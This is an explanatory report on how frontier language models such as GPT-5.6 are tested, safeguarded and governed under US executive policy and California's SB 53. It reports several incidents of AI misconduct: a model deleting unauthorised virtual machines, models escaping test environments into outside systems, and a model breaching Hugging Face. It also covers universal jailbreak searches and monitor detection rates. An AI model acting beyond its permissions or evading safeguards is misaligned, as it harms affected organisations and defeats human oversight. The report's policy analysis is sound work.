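# Governance of powerful language models: oversight, transparency and public discussion before deployment

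## How a powerful language model comes to be released

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and uses them to produce text, code and other output. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and sell access to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them or by the abilities they show in tests. Deploying a model means making it available for use, normally to people outside the company that built it.

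Governing frontier models involves deciding, before deployment, what to test, what protections to add, what to publish and when to release them. Developers still make most of these decisions themselves, under laws that are new and partly unfinished.

GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released broadly in July 2026, went through all the usual steps. Sol is the most capable, and Terra and Luna are cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains much of the public record of their path to release. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, test results, risks and safeguards.

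### Four dangers, and the company frameworks that address them

Most proposals for governing frontier models address four dangers. A model might help people without specialist training make and use a biological weapon. It might find and exploit software flaws, letting attackers damage important computer systems faster or on a larger scale. People might lose control of a model and be unable to reliably direct, modify or shut it down. And models that do the work of AI researchers might speed up AI development so much that oversight and safeguards fall behind.

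OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) presented the framework in May as its response to new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

That document is an example of a safety framework, a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, surveyed the published frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) and found nine elements that recur.

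| Element | What the company undertakes | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name levels of ability that call for stronger protection | 9 |
| Security of model weights | To guard the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | To limit misuse once people can use the model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | To hold a model back if dangerous abilities arrive before adequate protection | 9 |
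| Conditions for halting development | To stop building it in the same circumstances | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | To fix when and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | To arrange oversight of the framework, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | To revise the framework over time | 12 |

A count of this kind shows that a commitment exists, but not how strict it is. For biological weapons, Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use them. OpenAI's threshold was "meaningful" help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. xAI committed to deploying a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have to judge how much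 a model would help a real person. xAI can rely on a test result, though its test measures how often the model answers, not how much it knows.

The survey also found that company frameworks most often covered the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Fewer frameworks covered loss of control, and those that did used various names for it.

GPT-5.6 was governed by OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company wrote for its own purposes and keeps alongside the one it wrote for regulators. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by mid-August, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

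### Training and internal use

In training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well. Developers and regulators measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 2.7 by 0.4. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

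A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. European Union law sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and Californian law sets one at 10^26. A leading AI chip in 2024 had a top speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations, while 10,000 chips working together would need just under 12 days. For 10^26 operations, the 10,000 chips would need about 116 days. Real training takes longer because chips run well below top speed.

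OpenAI alone decided how to train GPT-5.6. The company later listed the kinds of training data it used: public information and material from partners, users and people it employs to train models. At this stage a developer can still change almost anything, including the data and the training methods, or stop altogether, but outsiders seldom know that there is anything to discuss.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often begins well before public release. OpenAI's staff used a version of Sol for programming before the model was final, and OpenAI says it considerably sped up the company's development work. An automated monitor read the model's chain of thought, the written working it produces before it answers, and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Sol reached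 that level more often than its predecessor GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines, but Sol could not find them and ran its clean-up on three others instead. OpenAI found no cases at level 4, which covers acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

The company again decides who may use the model and for what. It can still retrain the model, narrow its permissions or withdraw it from staff. OpenAI told METR about incidents from this period, and the public read summaries in the system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation added at this stage for the company's next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The evaluation checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and it can delay internal use.

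### Evaluation against thresholds

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and the company must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it brings a new kind of threat, and the company then needs safeguards during development as well.

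The biological tests show how OpenAI arrives at a rating. The company ran four evaluations for the High threshold, all testing whether a model can help with practical laboratory work. One consists of 350 questions about faults in virology experiments. OpenAI set its warning mark at 31%, about the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile, and Sol scored 55.5%. The GPT-5.6 models passed the mark on three of the four tests, though OpenAI thought two of those might have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. It treated all three models as High "precautionarily". No model passed the mark on any of the three harder tests of biological design, which stand in for the Critical threshold.

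OpenAI also rated the family High in cybersecurity. To rule out Critical, it set Sol to work for days at a time on widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. Sol found real weaknesses and some components of an attack, but never a complete, working attack. All three models fell below High in AI self-improvement, OpenAI's name for automated AI research.

OpenAI chose most of these tests, set the thresholds (in some cases after surveying outside experts) and made the final judgement. It describes the scores as a lower bound because better prompting or further training could bring out more ability.

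A possible Critical rating changes the order of events. On 7 August 2026, a month after the broad release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It had also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it held one large training run back until 28 August, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts. By 1 September it had settled on Critical, and it released the model two days later. Because OpenAI chose to disclose the danger, outsiders heard of it almost four weeks before release.

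### Safeguards and outside testing

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model's use, such as refusals, monitoring or limits on access. GPT-5.6 has several layers of safeguards. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biological or cybersecurity content and passes anything suspicious to a second, slower model, which can block the answer. Other systems look for patterns across a user's account. Vetted researchers can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

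None of these layers catches everything. On deliberately hard examples, OpenAI found that the monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the dangerous biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Anything that gets past all the layers is part of the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. If this risk exceeds the level that OpenAI considers acceptable, the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* rules out deployment until further measures lower it to that level.

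Safeguards are also the easiest part of the system for a developer to change late in the process. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, methods of evading the safeguards that work on many different requests. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, that jailbreak no longer worked on any of the tasks.

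From 3 June, four private firms also searched for jailbreaks, and before launch OpenAI fixed what they found. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before release, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific methods, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Three other organisations tested Sol for particular dangers: SecureBio for biology, Irregular for hacking and Apollo Research for deception. The British institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

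An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer, with no financial interest in it, that tests models or checks the developer's claims. Not every outside tester meets that description. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and finding ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also point out that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

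METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 under a non-disclosure agreement, with access to the model's unedited chain of thought and to a version without the usual restrictions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR understood this review to concern only confidentiality, and changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

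### The decision to release

Before OpenAI releases a powerful model, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews one internal report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The public sees only a summary of the safeguards report, because the full version contains details that could help an attacker.

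The US government also influenced the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, the model would go first to a small group of trusted partners. The company had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and it gave them the partners' names. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, two White House offices had raised concerns, and the administration was to approve customers case by case.

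This was a staged release, in which a developer expands access step by step, from a few chosen users to the general public. During each stage, the developer can still adjust safeguards or delay the next step. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with ordinary work. It complied with the request but added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

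Broad release followed about two weeks later, and OpenAI published the full system card on 9 July. Most people outside the company and its circle of testers, officials and partners got their first detailed account of the model's risks from the 26 June announcement and this card, after the main decisions had been made.

### After release

Customers use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's products and programming interface, so OpenAI can continue to monitor and change it. The company continues its automated search for jailbreaks, has a team to respond to new ones, and can restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse. After a serious incident, staff investigate and determine whether the law requires them to notify the authorities.

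The model itself can also change after release. In August OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, with a separate system card, while its programming tool kept using the July versions. OpenAI also added a new set of tests to the original card on 3 August. Someone reading a system card months after launch may need to check which version of the model it describes.

Much of this control depends on the developer keeping the model on computers that it or its partners run. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them on suitable hardware. The developer can publish a better version, but it cannot monitor how people use the copies already in circulation or recall them, so the decision to release the model is close to final.

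### What is in dispute

People disagree first about who may decide on release. OpenAI's leaders made the decision on GPT-5.6 and delayed broad access at officials' request. Some proposals would keep government review voluntary, while others would give a public authority the legal power to forbid, delay or reverse a model's release. In the United States, people also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, could leave states such as California with much less say.

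People also disagree about what developers must disclose, to whom and how early. Disclosing more makes a company's claims easier for outsiders to check, but some of the same details would help attackers or competitors. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publication alone cannot create well-founded trust, and they want auditors to have secure access to what companies keep private. Others put more weight on public disclosure, with legal penalties for false statements.

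The public's role is the least settled of all. At present most people encounter a frontier model as users, and OpenAI relies on learning from them. It starts with strict safeguards, then relaxes or tightens them based on how people use the model. Supporters of public deliberation want people to be heard earlier, through organised discussions in which ordinary people, usually chosen to represent a population, hear evidence and form a judgement. These discussions would have to fit into a release schedule that, for GPT-5.6, left about five weeks between the first outside search for jailbreaks and broad release.

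## The case for voluntary review by government

OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the request of US officials, though no law required it to. Under voluntary review, a developer lets the government examine a model before release but keeps the final decision. Voluntary review became official US policy on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it normally needs a basis in existing law to bind private companies.

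Supporters want officials to learn early what the strongest models can do, so the country can prepare. They oppose licensing, in which a company needs the state's permission before releasing a model.

### Why supporters prefer cooperation

The most prominent argument for voluntary review is about international competition, above all with China. Supporters argue that if an American company has to wait three months for a permit, a Chinese rival can use that time to catch up. In the foreword to *Winning the Race* (2025), the White House's action plan for AI, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. He opened the 2026 order by attributing America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

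Voluntary review can also delay a release. A 30-day review takes 30 days whether or not the law requires it, and a voluntary request from officials delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. However, a developer can withdraw from a voluntary review that takes too long. That is a good reason to oppose permits with no time limit, but a weaker reason to oppose a compulsory review with a fixed deadline.

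Supporters also argue that lawmakers who write rules early will guess wrong about the dangers. Recent experience gives this some support, since some of OpenAI's biology tests may already be too easy and the company has had to rewrite its safety framework. A statute that had fixed such details two years earlier would now need amending. But a legislature can make testing compulsory and let an agency choose the tests, so this is mainly an argument against detailed statutes.

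Binding rules may also favour large companies. If compulsory testing cost $10 million for each model, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up might give up. Lawmakers can reduce this problem with a compute threshold, as California and the European Union have done, because few small firms can afford to train a model above it. Voluntary review can also favour incumbents if officials and leading developers decide together which businesses get the best tools first.

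The US government cannot make a Chinese company submit an open-weight model for review before publishing it. An attacker whom a US developer turns away can use that model instead if it is good enough. While it is not, controls on American models still delay attackers. Voluntary review does not cover foreign models either, so the availability of foreign models is a weak reason to prefer it to compulsory review. It is a better reason to strengthen defences, because fixing a software flaw protects against attackers whichever model they use.

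The positive case for voluntary review is that it gives the government knowledge it lacks. Developers know their models best and may be more open with a partner than with a regulator who can refuse a permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that a review window gives agencies time to look for offensive and defensive uses of a model before its public release. That could help them spot vulnerabilities and likely forms of misuse earlier.

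LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and that Anthropic called it an important step for American leadership in AI. Both companies had an interest in avoiding a licensing requirement, so their approval is weak evidence that the policy protects the public, but it does suggest that they were willing to take part.

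### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers defence before review. Section 2 gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the security of military, intelligence and civilian government networks. It also directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

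The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members were to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones they found and decide which to fix first. This part of the order best addresses the problem of foreign models.

Section 3 sets up the review of new models, and agencies had 60 days to design it. It works as follows.

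Agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no score, compute threshold or list of tests.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify for designation. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only advises on the design of the process. The key decision therefore rests with an intelligence agency rather than with CAISI, the civilian centre set up to test AI models.

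A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The general public may get the model much later. The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

Developers can work with the government to select the partners that get early access to a model. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. For example, a bank or power company could use the model to find and fix security weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have the same tool.

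Officials may not use the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit does not cancel any powers they may have under other laws.

The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. They can warn the developer or ask it to wait, and the developer can refuse. A standard clause bars anyone from suing the government to enforce the order, so a company whose review ran past 30 days could not rely on it in court.

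LaCasse, citing Politico, reports that Trump had planned to sign a version with a 90-day review period on 21 May. That period was almost three times as long as the one in the version he eventually signed. He abruptly rejected the earlier version after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who had left the White House in March to co-chair the president's council of science advisers. Politico's sources described three camps in the administration. Sacks favoured fewer constraints on innovation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on the strongest models. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily, which is roughly the approach Trump signed.

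Supporters value voluntary review because officials can change it quickly as the technology changes. In May, that flexibility also allowed Trump to cut 60 days from the proposed window without a vote, a public consultation or a published explanation of how long a useful test takes.

### From joint choice to government choice

By July, the process seemed less collaborative. CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had picked the users of its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar group called Daybreak. The White House opened the clearinghouse the same week, about two weeks after its deadline.

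A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials leave the release to the developer but decide who gets the model first. For a company that sells to large businesses, though, a government veto over early customers has some of the effect of a licence. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the change as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

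### A framework that the public cannot read

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a White House official had told Stanciuc that agencies had met the deadline and were discussing the next steps. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported the next day that the administration had not released the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start. The administration still had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

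The non-profit Protect Democracy sued over the secrecy under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. It reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

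There are good reasons to keep some details of these reviews secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on test questions they had seen, and a detailed list of what a model can break into would help attackers. But the government could publish which companies take part, how long reviews last and what kinds of danger officials look for without revealing any test questions.

In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In November an Associated Press investigation, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards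 for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

This weakens the argument that cooperation builds the state's expertise. The NSA may have a large and capable team working on the reviews, but outsiders cannot tell. The civilian body whose work they could once read appears to have lost standing in the same months that the government took on more responsibility.

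### The dispute over British testing

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them (cited in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

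A senior US official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), gave the more practical reason that the White House wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. That fits the executive order, in which the government sees models before its partners do.

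The drawback was the loss of a skilled tester that had repeatedly broken through GPT-5.6's safeguards. Different teams tend to find different weaknesses, so American testers might have missed some that this one would have found. The two governments could also have tested at the same time without delaying the schedule.

By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. Developers had apparently followed an unpublished policy and then learned that it no longer applied.

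### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By late September, AI models had been breaking into other organisations' systems, a more visible problem for the administration than hacking by criminals. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

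On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, regardless of a system's capability.

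The signatories agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
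- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks thought the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a business case for it, saying "Safety is how trust is earned." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also signed but called the document only "a start". Its text leaves room for later laws, and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

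The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments the White House published that evening.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house group that keeps watch on model safety |
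| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates improve on the September text because they make it possible to see whether a company has kept its word, but they are easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor by 31 December and receive the first report a year later, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company also hires its own auditor, so Brundage and colleagues' concern about auditors who depend on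 their clients applies here too.

### Where the Congressional Research Service sees gaps

The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways voluntary review under the order could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

Participation so far supports the administration's case. OpenAI accepted a limited first release for GPT-5.6, six companies signed the Accord, and OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the executive order. But it is hard to know how freely they cooperate, because in June the government had also ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most capable models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension order affected companies' compliance. If companies take part because they fear such an order, the system is less voluntary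 than its supporters claim. Without that fear, a developer under commercial pressure can leave. A new company that has never dealt with the White House might not join at all.

The charge that the criteria may be too narrow is harder to judge because the criteria are classified. Supporters can reply that the NSA Director can lower the threshold as soon as a new danger appears, faster than any legislature could. But the Director can raise it just as easily, and neither change would have to be public. Congress could partly address this objection by requiring regular confidential briefings on the threshold and on which models have met it.

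Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. OpenAI's search for a full cyberattack by GPT-5.6 Sol ran for days at a time, and British testers often needed only hours to defeat the safeguards. But the order's main purpose is to give defenders a head start, and repairing a weakness across thousands of hospitals and utilities takes longer than finding it. Defenders may get more time, because only trusted partners have the model for a period after the 30 days, and a developer may approach the government earlier. Both depend on the developer's goodwill, however, since the order sets no minimum length for either stage.

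The Congressional Research Service also warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems gives hackers and foreign spies a valuable target. It adds that the order came with no new money, so agencies have to run the reviews and the clearinghouse from existing budgets. A compulsory scheme would carry the same security risk, but it would be more likely to have its own funding, since Congress would have to create it.

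### What a cyber-only trigger misses

Under the order, the government selects models to examine based on a test of hacking ability. This test covers only one of the four dangers that most proposals address. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but was only average at hacking, would not qualify.

For general-purpose models, the gap may be smaller than it appears, because abilities tend to rise together. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-5.6 High in both biology and cybersecurity. A hacking test could therefore identify most of the models that deserve closer review for other reasons. It would work much less well for a specialised biology model, or for one whose developer had deliberately removed its hacking skills. Even when a model qualifies, nothing in the order directs officials to test its biological knowledge.

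Loss of control is a different problem, because a cyber benchmark measures what a model can do when asked. Two models could have the same score even if only one stays within its instructions. In the incidents that led to the Accord, models entered systems that nobody had asked them to enter. Some failures involve no hacking. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

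The 30-day window comes before a model goes to outside partners, but by then the company may have used it internally for months. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased. Automated AI research, the fourth danger, would also happen mostly inside the company, so a review tied to release could come too late to affect it.

The administration has since widened its attention. The Accord covers biological and chemical risks as well as models that act outside their instructions, and on 9 October the task force told developers they must report security incidents. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is building a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". So far, though, the companies and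 the auditors they hire are responsible for checking the dangers outside cybersecurity. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

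## The case for disclosure required by law

Officials can learn a great deal about a new model through voluntary review without the public learning anything. Supporters of mandatory disclosure want to fix that first. They favour laws that require developers to publish how they manage severe risks, report dangerous incidents to the state and pay a penalty if they mislead people. Under these laws, developers would still decide when to release a model.

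California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first US state law of this kind. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has a stricter regime.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for starting with disclosure has five premises:

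1. Developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, how often safeguards fail and what goes wrong during internal use.
2. Legislators and regulators lack this evidence, and companies share it unevenly when sharing is optional.
3. Rules written without evidence may put the wrong requirements into law, where they are hard to remove.
4. Waiting for harm to supply the evidence may mean waiting for a catastrophe.
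5. Compulsory disclosure costs little compared with licensing, and leaves every later policy open.

The conclusion is that the law should compel the evidence first, and that legislators should then use it to decide what else to require.

Anthropic, itself a developer, concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies. It offered three measurements to help: how much AI research its models perform, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The figures are useful, but Anthropic chose them and can stop publishing them. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it similarly found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

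The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Disclosure leaves later policies open only if nothing irreversible happens while legislators are reading.

### Two dilemmas about timing

The worry about acting too early or too late is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change its course easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, planners in a city with 100 cars could lay out its streets in almost any way, but they would have little idea what traffic jams and smog were like. By the time the city had a million cars, they would understand both problems, but the suburbs would already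 be built.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. The technology changes so quickly that an early response may entrench policies that do not work, while a delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was mainly concerned with losing control as a technology spreads, whereas the evidence dilemma is about the risk of acting too early or too late because nobody knows enough yet.

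Disclosure helps with the evidence dilemma, because legislators learn sooner, but does much less about Collingridge's problem. While officials study the reports, hospitals, banks and programmers continue to build their work around the models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, however informative its documentation. Starting with disclosure therefore makes most sense if dangers grow gradually enough to show up in reports before they cause severe harm. They may not. OpenAI disclosed the danger of its Astra model less than four weeks before release, so a quarterly report to the state could have missed the whole episode.

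Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify", an idea from a 2025 report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then check the claims. Tax returns work similarly, in that taxpayers fill in the forms and the authorities audit some of them.

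SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It gives no state body a specific power to test a model or inspect a developer's records, and it does not require an outside audit. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Some contributors to their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives developers' reports, so they know the subject well but are not detached observers.

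### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and set up the expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) archives the full text of the law, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and designs for general use. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar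 year. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. This leaves a gap in cybersecurity. If a criminal closely directs a model through a billion-dollar attack, the model has arguably acted with meaningful human oversight, and the definition may not apply.

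A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights, responds to incidents and manages the dangers of internal use. The law does not specify how strict these measures must be. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could weaken a commitment and release a model before disclosing the change.

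Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

"Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A preview for business customers could count, so the report might be due at the start of a staged release. But a developer can comply by publishing the report and the model at the same time, which gives outsiders no time to comment before release.

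Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The public does not see them.

**Incidents.** A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of incident:

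- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

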